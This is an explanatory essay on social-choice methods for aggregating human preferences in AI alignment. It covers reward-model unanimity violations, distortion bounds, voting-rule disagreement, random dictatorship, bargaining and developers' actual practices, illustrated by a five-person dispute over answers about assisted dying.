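*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard method isn't robust to near-duplicates and proposes a weighted loss that is. The weights are calculated by treating all possible responses as points in a space where similar responses are close together. Each candidate's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Four versions of A divide up roughly the region that one version had, so together they count about as much as one. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

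The result still depends on what counts as similar. Refusals to discuss a topic tend to resemble one another. If D's region of the space were less than a quarter the size of A's and C's combined, A would win under the weighted loss even with no duplicates on the list.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

So far, each response's score could be set independently of the others. In that case the usual loss respects unanimity, because the Borda count does. But a real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it calculates each score from the response's features. Changing the score of one response then changes the scores of others.

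In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show that fitting one reward model to many annotators' preferences can violate the Pareto principle. They study linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume that each annotator's own ranking also comes from such a sum, so the model could represent any one annotator perfectly. For the Bradley–Terry loss, and for each of a broad class of other convex losses, there is a case in which all the annotators prefer one response to another but the fitted model ranks them the other way round.

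*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example, which shows that this can happen even with a single annotator. In the version below, the annotator gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. The reward model's two weights can be any numbers whose squares add up to 1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Annotator's value | Fitted reward |
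|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights with the lowest loss are about 1.00 and 0.06, and they rank Z above Y although the only annotator prefers Y. X differs greatly from Y and Z, mainly in the first feature, so relying on that feature greatly reduces the loss on the two comparisons that involve X. Y and Z are so alike that ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss.

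Ge and colleagues' theorem does not limit the weights in this way. But disagreement among annotators has a similar effect, because a large gap between two responses' scores produces a large loss whenever an annotator prefers the lower-scoring one.

Ge and colleagues tried a loss that counts only the majority's choice on each pair. The fitted model then matches the majority's ranking whenever there is one that a linear model can represent, but it can still violate unanimity, as can every other linear rule that uses only the majority's choices. They also found a rule that satisfies both conditions. It considers only rankings that some linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It fills the places from the top down, each time choosing the response with the highest Copeland score that still leaves one of these rankings possible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards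 in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates both conditions less than the usual linear model does on synthetic and real data, though it does not eliminate the violations.

Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks.

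Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Any two responses are separated by a direction and a distance in feature space. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all the distances are equal, a linear model trained in the usual way respects unanimity, as long as the annotators don't all have the same preferences. If the distances vary with direction, the model can again violate unanimity. Even with ideal data, the model may go against a majority, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. A rule that always followed the majority would have to switch completely from one group's preferences to another's when the first group's share fell from 51 to 49 per cent.

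These failures require unanimity, so they may matter little with large groups of annotators, who rarely all agree. But some developers have an AI system compare responses according to a short list of written principles, and Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating each principle as a voter. With three voters, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, unanimity is common, and a reward model could prefer a response that is worse on all three. In the published examples, though, the two responses in the reversed pair are nearly identical. The examples show that a model could rank D above C, but they give little reason to expect this when two answers differ as much as C and D do.

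### What comparisons leave out

A designer might want to maximize people's total utility instead of following a voting rule. Comparisons carry some information about utility if people choose less reliably when they care less. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers y to z with probability

σ(η × (utility of y − utility of z))

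Here η (which they write as β) measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If η is 10, someone whose utilities for two answers differ by 0.1 chooses the one they prefer 73 per cent of the time, rising to 99 per cent if the difference is 0.5.

This isn't enough to identify the answer with the highest total utility. Suppose there are 21 people, a long list of answers and an η of 10. One person gives a special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The other 20 people give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. When the special answer is compared with another, the one person nearly always chooses it, while each of the 20 chooses it slightly less than half the time. These effects almost exactly cancel, so every answer wins about half its comparisons with every other, even though the special answer has a total utility of 1 and each of the others has 0.2.

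If the designer has one comparison from each of many such people, no rule can find the special answer, because nothing in the data distinguishes it. With more comparisons from each person, we could notice the person who always chooses the same answer, though neither the Borda count nor maximal lotteries use information about who made which choice. Halpern and colleagues report that in some simplified models, two comparisons per person are enough to work out a population's mix of preferences.

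Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by a method's distortion. For a given population, divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility that the method's policy achieves. Distortion is the largest this ratio can be for any population, so a distortion of 5 guarantees at least a fifth of the best possible average. When η is large and training is free to move as far as it likes from the starting model, they prove these bounds:

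| Method | Distortion | When η is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | At least about η and at most about η²/4 | At most 25 |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | 5 |
| Any rule with one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least 5 |

Nash learning therefore has the best guarantee possible from such data. The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices, so its top model could give users a much lower average utility than one ranked below it.

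The usual loss can do far worse when training has to keep the model close to its starting point. Suppose nearly everybody loves answer c, slightly likes a and gets nothing from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Annotators see c in almost every comparison, and a and b nearly always lose to it, but the minority's choices can give b a slightly better record than a. This does no harm if training can move the model to c. But if the starting model almost never writes c, the choice is effectively between a and b, and training moves the model to b. In cases like this, the distortion of the usual loss grows exponentially with η, while Nash learning's stays at about η/2. The example only works if annotators see responses very different from the ones the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion gets when annotators compare the model's own responses.

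These are worst cases, so a method with a better guarantee can still do worse in a particular case. With the original numbers for the five people, C has a total of 3.1 and A has 3. The usual loss picks C, the best answer, while Nash learning picks A, whose total is about 3 per cent lower. If *w* were 0.9 instead of 1, A would have the higher total, and Nash learning would find the best answer while the usual loss would miss it.

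Distortion also presupposes a way to compare one person's utility with another's. Gölz and colleagues use the same η for everybody, so if two people choose between a pair of answers equally reliably, the model treats the choice as mattering equally to both. If the opponents of assisted dying made fewer mistakes than the supporters only because they read the responses more carefully, the model would count their preferences as stronger.

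## What a designer can do when the rules disagree

With the original utilities, the rules covered so far give these results in the five-person example:

| Result | Rules |
|---|---|
| A | Majority voting; plurality; highest median grade; minimum-to-mean, variance and mean-absolute-difference normalization; reward model trained on majority labels; Nash learning |
| C | Borda count; maximin; range and mean-to-maximum normalization; Nash product with zeros at each person's least favourite answer; reward model trained on individual labels |
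| A, B or C | Unanimity; Harsanyi's weighted sum, depending on *w* |
| A (60%) or B (40%) | Random dictatorship, explained below |

The main dispute is between A, which argues for assisted dying as three of the five want, and C, which sets out both sides.

### How often rules disagree on real data

In political elections, most of the usual rules pick the same winner. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* compares Condorcet methods with instant-runoff voting in about 4,000 real elections. Condorcet methods elect any candidate who beats every other head to head, while instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. The methods picked the same winner in the overwhelming majority of elections. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 536 of 538 ranked elections in the United States and 1,056 of 1,070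 Scottish council elections had a Condorcet winner. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Unexpected Consensus Among Voting Methods* describes similar agreement in elections at a psychologists' association, in a comparison that also included plurality and the Borda count.

Other kinds of vote produce less agreement. Of 22,309 online polls that *BallotRank* examined, only 74 per cent had a Condorcet winner. An AI system that chooses among many answers using a few people's rankings may be more like those polls than like a city election.

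Procedural details, such as how many candidates each voter may rank, can also change the winner. When *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) varied this limit, 25 per cent of the elections had two different winners and another 14 elections had three, partly because a limit of one turns the election into a plurality vote.

Some of these disagreements are about a compromise like C. According to *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026), a candidate who would beat each of two rivals head to head loses under instant-runoff voting only when they have the fewest first choices. Suppose one supporter of assisted dying decided that a fair hearing was best. C would then beat every other answer by at least three votes to two, but instant-runoff voting would eliminate it because only one person ranks it first.

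How much people lose under a different rule is a separate question. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, using four sets of real choices between pairs of options. They estimated each participant's preferences from that person's own choices, found the policy with the highest total utility, and compared it with random dictatorship, which settles each decision as one randomly chosen participant would.

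| What people chose between | Utility lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients needing a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Groups to save in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The percentages are shares of what people could gain over picking between the two options at random. The loss is smaller where majorities are larger. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people and the food data from only 19, so the food figure in particular may not apply to other groups.

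These figures suggest that the choice of rule can matter a good deal even where majority cycles are rare. In the chatbot data, some people did worse than they would have with random answers, even under the policy with the highest total. But the figures don't show how often two rules pick different options, since rules could disagree often about things that hardly matter. Like Gölz and colleagues' model, the method assumes that people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences.

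### Choosing a rule by its properties

A designer can list the properties they want and keep only the rules that have them. Anyone who cares about those properties then has a reason to favour those rules. As we saw earlier, a designer who wants an answer that no majority would replace has a reason to favour A, and one who wants to spare people their least favourite answer has a reason to favour C.

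A designer who wants both properties has to decide which comes first. Abramowitz and Mattei discuss a procedure called Voting by Axioms, in which the designer ranks the properties and each decision follows the first one that leaves only one possible outcome. In the example, one order gives A and the other gives C (if we add to the second property that the answer must not be one everybody would replace). The designer then has to choose an order instead of *w*, the relative weight on each opponent of assisted dying.

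Abramowitz and Mattei also prove that a rule built from a set of requirements can violate those requirements. Suppose a designer requires the rule "always give A" on weekdays and "always give C" at weekends. This requirement determines the answer for every day, but a single rule that produces those answers is neither "always give A" nor "always give C", so it violates the requirement every day. This can happen only when a requirement concerns the rule itself as well as its results.

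Some designers know what they want to maximize but have only people's rankings. *Optimal Voting* (2026) describes a result by Weber that the Borda count gives the highest total utility in large groups if people's utilities are independent and spread evenly over the same interval. A designer who wants to maximize total utility therefore has a good reason to use the Borda count if those assumptions are roughly right. The paper extends this approach to other aims, including giving priority to people who are worse off.

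The right rule may also depend on what people were asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of annotators judging whether a text is harmful. If most of them don't notice a certain kind of insult, a majority vote will count it as harmless, so a designer might give more weight to the judgments of the people it targets, who tend to know more about its effects. An error theorist who wants to avoid harming people can accept this argument, because it is about who has better information.

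Often several rules still remain. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose choosing the most consistent one:

1. Split the voters into two groups at random.
2. Apply each rule to both groups and count the pairs of options that the two results put in a different order, with ties counting as half.
3. Repeat this many times and choose the rule with the lowest average.

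A developer who can afford only a small sample of annotators has a practical reason to prefer a result that doesn't depend much on who was sampled. Conferences have the same reason to want decisions that don't depend much on who the reviewers are. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, two panels reviewed the same papers, and one panel rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted.

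In the five-person example, the average is about 3.5 of the six pairs for majority voting, 2.9 for the Borda count and 1.9 for plurality. Plurality is the most consistent, so A wins. But plurality ranks C and D as tied because neither is anyone's first choice, even though all five people prefer C to D. A designer who excluded plurality for this would choose the Borda count instead, and C would win. Five people are too few for this method to be useful, but its result will always depend on which rules the designer allows. Berker and colleagues have to exclude rules that ignore the voters, because a rule that always gives the same ranking is perfectly consistent.

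### Letting people vote on the rule

The five people could vote on the rule instead. If they care only about the system's answer, they will rank the rules by the answers those rules produce. Suppose the ballot contains only majority voting, which gives A, and the Borda count, which gives C. Majority voting wins by three votes to two. Deciding by Borda count would give the same result, because with two options it always agrees with the majority.

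If the ballot also includes a rule that always gives B and one that always gives D, the five people rank the four rules exactly as they rank the four answers. Majority voting wins if they choose among the rules by majority vote, and the Borda count wins if they use the Borda count. Voting on how to hold this vote would have the same problem.

Economists call a rule self-selective if it chooses itself in votes like these. Semih Koray proved in 2000 that when there are at least three options, only dictatorships are always self-selective, respect unanimity and treat the options alike. So a designer who wants the last two properties without a dictator can't find a rule that always chooses itself.

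Choosing the rule by a formula doesn't avoid impossibility results either. Berker and colleagues consider three conditions on a method for picking rules:

- If everyone's ranking is turned upside down, the chosen scoring rule is turned upside down too.
- If only people's first choices contain any information, the method picks plurality.
- If it picks the same rule for two separate groups, it picks that rule for the combined group.

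They prove that no method that treats people alike can meet all three.

The regress can still stop in practice. If there are only two rules on the ballot, people may accept a majority vote between them, although someone has to choose which two rules to include. People may also agree on a rule when they don't know which side of future disputes they will be on, as Buchanan and Tullock hoped. Or they may care about the procedure for its own sake, though such preferences can be mixed with self-interest. Abramowitz and Mattei imagine someone who thinks a conference should choose its best paper by plurality voting, but who would accept any rule that picked their own paper.

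A vote on the rule gives the designer a reason to use the winning rule if people are more willing to accept results from a rule they helped choose. But a different ballot might have had a different winner.

### Drawing lots

Random dictatorship picks one person at random and does what that person wants. In the example, it chooses A with 60 per cent probability and B with 40 per cent. It doesn't require comparing people's utilities, and it gives everyone the same chance of being picked.

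Random dictatorship also gives nobody a reason to lie, because your ranking matters only if you are picked, and then you get your first choice. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that if people can have any preferences over three or more options, random dictatorship is the only kind of rule that both removes the incentive to lie and respects unanimity. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that more rules qualify when people's preferences have a simpler structure. One such rule settles each question by a separate majority vote between two answers.

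A developer may already be using something close to random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, standard reward-model training gives each person the same average utility as letting a randomly chosen annotator decide each question. This applies when the model chooses between two answers with the reward model's predicted probabilities. In our example, if the model always chose the higher-scoring answer, it would follow the Borda count. If it instead used the predicted probabilities and was given each of the six pairs of answers equally often, it would choose A 30 per cent of the time, as would a randomly chosen member of the five.

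The main problem with random dictatorship is that it never chooses a compromise, such as C, that nobody ranks first. It gives each supporter an expected utility of 0.6 and each opponent 0.4, but a coin toss between A and C would give them 0.7 and 0.475. All five would prefer the toss, so a designer who wants to respect unanimous preferences between gambles has a reason to reject random dictatorship.

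Random dictatorship can also ignore how much people care. Suppose 99 people would each pay a penny to get X instead of Y, and one person would pay $100 to get Y. Random dictatorship picks X 99 times out of 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the loss of total utility can be an arbitrarily large share of the possible gain, although they found no cases that extreme in their four datasets.

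The designer must also decide how often to draw. With a separate draw for each conversation, people who ask the same question can get opposite answers. A single draw for all conversations gives everyone the same answer, but two or three of the five people, depending on the draw, will always get their least favourite.

### Bargaining

The five people could also negotiate. The Nash solution to a bargaining problem is the outcome with the highest Nash product, with each person's zero at the disagreement point. If the five can agree on a lottery as well as on a definite answer, the example works out as follows:

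| If they don't agree | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| Each person is as badly off as with their least favourite answer | A 33%, C 67% |
| The system declines to answer (D) | A 28%, C 72% |
| The system uses random dictatorship | A 48%, C 52% |
| The system gives A | A |
| The system gives B | B |

Another method, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain. If D is the disagreement point, it gives A a probability of 27 per cent, almost the same as the Nash solution. So in this example, the method of bargaining matters much less than what happens if the talks fail. The result also depends on who the parties are. If the supporters and opponents negotiate as two blocs instead of as five individuals, the Nash solution gives A a probability of only 18 per cent when D is the disagreement point.

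Someone has to set the disagreement point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an agreement may be fair if everyone gains relative to a starting position that was itself fair. An error theorist can't accept that as a moral fact, but can look for a starting position that the people concerned are willing to accept. Sometimes a starting position exists without anybody choosing it. In Critch's example of two countries that might share an AI system, the starting position is whatever they would get from building rival systems.

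A designer can protect people without holding negotiations by setting a minimum for each person and then maximizing total utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider several minimums, including what the person would get under random dictatorship. In the example, with *w* at 1, that last minimum leads to a lottery with a one-in-three chance of A and a two-in-three chance of C. The supporters do exactly as well as under random dictatorship, and the opponents do much better.

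In the chatbot data, such minimums lowered average utility, and stricter minimums lowered it more. Most of the loss came from accommodating a few people whose preferences conflicted sharply with everyone else's. A designer might accept that loss if the goal is to keep every user rather than to please most of them.

### Making less depend on the rule

Three other responses don't give a reason to prefer any rule, but they can reduce how much depends on choosing one.

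The designer could act only where a range of plausible rules agree. Majority voting, the Borda count, range normalization and variance normalization all rank A and C above B and D, but they disagree about the order within each pair. The designer can therefore discard B and D, which is as much as Sen's partial comparability achieved with *w* between a half and 2. In most political elections, this approach would be enough to pick a winner. But somebody has to decide which rules are plausible. If the designer added a rule that gave the two opponents 13 times the weight of the supporters, B could no longer be discarded.

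When the rules disagree, doing nothing may not be neutral either. Declining to answer is option D, and all five people prefer C. In medicine, waiting can be worse. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the importance that different people attach to facts about a patient. It first scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, but notes that the weights themselves could be made to add up to 1 instead. Someone who cares equally about two facts has 41 per cent more influence under the first method than under the second, relative to someone who cares about only one. A hospital could check whether both methods select the same patient, but if they don't, it still has to give the heart to someone.

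A designer can also give different users different behaviour. The three supporters could get A and the two opponents B, so that everyone gets their favourite. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when an AI system has little effect on anyone else, people lose little by having separate systems. This works well for things like tone, length and the amount of technical detail.

Personalization works less well if people care what the system tells others. Suppose each opponent's utility depends partly on the average value they assign to the answers the other four people get. With separate answers, three of those four get A, which the opponent values at 0, and one gets B, which the opponent values at 1. If this average makes up more than a fifteenth of an opponent's utility, that opponent would rather everybody got C. The supporters would prefer everybody to get A if they care at all about what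 others hear. Assisted dying is also a legal question, and all five people have to live under the same law. Personalization cannot remove that conflict, and it might make it worse if each side hears only arguments for its own view.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each assistant serve its own users as long as it doesn't harm or endanger other people. This limit is sensible for a designer who wants to avoid conflict, but people disagree about what counts as harm. Someone would still need a rule for settling that disagreement, though perhaps less often than if all users had to share one set of answers.

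The designer could also postpone the decision. One commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests negotiating a little now, perhaps by dividing some resources equally between competing values, and leaving most of the aggregation until people understand it better. Until then, the designer would judge a rule by how well it works as a temporary measure. The commenter compares this to how an organization of five people with different values would proceed.

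An error theorist can have good reasons to wait, since people may learn more about what they want and how different rules work in practice. Waiting is most useful when the choices made in the meantime are easy to reverse. But the system needs a temporary rule to answer users who ask about assisted dying today, and that rule can affect the later decision. If the system gives A for now and the two opponents stop using it, a later vote among its users will be unanimous for A. A designer who wants to keep the question open therefore has a reason to prefer C for now, since it is nobody's worst answer.

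### Leaving it to political institutions

People outside private companies could make some of these decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems and for a larger public role in designing those systems. They think companies have strong incentives to build systems that reflect their own interests, so a single system meant to serve everyone's preferences could end up imposing its creators' values.

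An error theorist can't say that democratic authority is morally legitimate, but may still value what democratic institutions do. These institutions settle disputes in ways that many people already accept, and the losing side can try again at the next election. If a company chose the rule, the two opponents might have no way to challenge it except to leave.

These institutions have aggregation rules too. A legislature usually decides by majority vote, so if its members were divided like the five people, it would choose A. A government might also prefer whichever answer suited its own policy. A national legislature doesn't represent a chatbot's users in other countries. No legislature has time to decide how a chatbot should answer each question, but it could decide more general matters, such as whether chatbots may campaign on political issues, and leave the details to developers.

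Leaving the decision to a political institution gives the designer a reason to use a particular rule only if the institution chooses one. It does settle who decides, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call a governance question that their method doesn't address.

### What developers have done

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves how their systems should handle such disagreements. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them, by default, to give balanced information on contested political questions and not to volunteer their own opinions. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI also asks for a fair account of the main perspectives. Both approaches would probably lead to an answer like C, but neither document gives a formula for combining users' preferences. Companies with customers on both sides have an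 obvious motive to choose C even without a formula.

Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people and compared their views with its Model Spec. OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to make.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. They used a more definite rule. They divided voters into groups with similar opinions, then scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated share of each group that agreed with it. A statement that one group rejects gets a low score, however popular it is with the others. If the supporters and opponents of assisted dying formed two groups and both were willing to vote for C, C would easily beat A.

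Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (*Science*, 2024) would treat the same four answers differently. Members of a small group write their views on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that might express common ground. The system predicts how each member would rank the drafts and chooses one by the Schulze method, a Condorcet method. If the drafts were A, B, C and D, A would win. But the model is meant to write statements that the whole group will support, so it might never draft a one-sided answer like A. In that case, which statements the model drafts could matter more than how the system counts the rankings.
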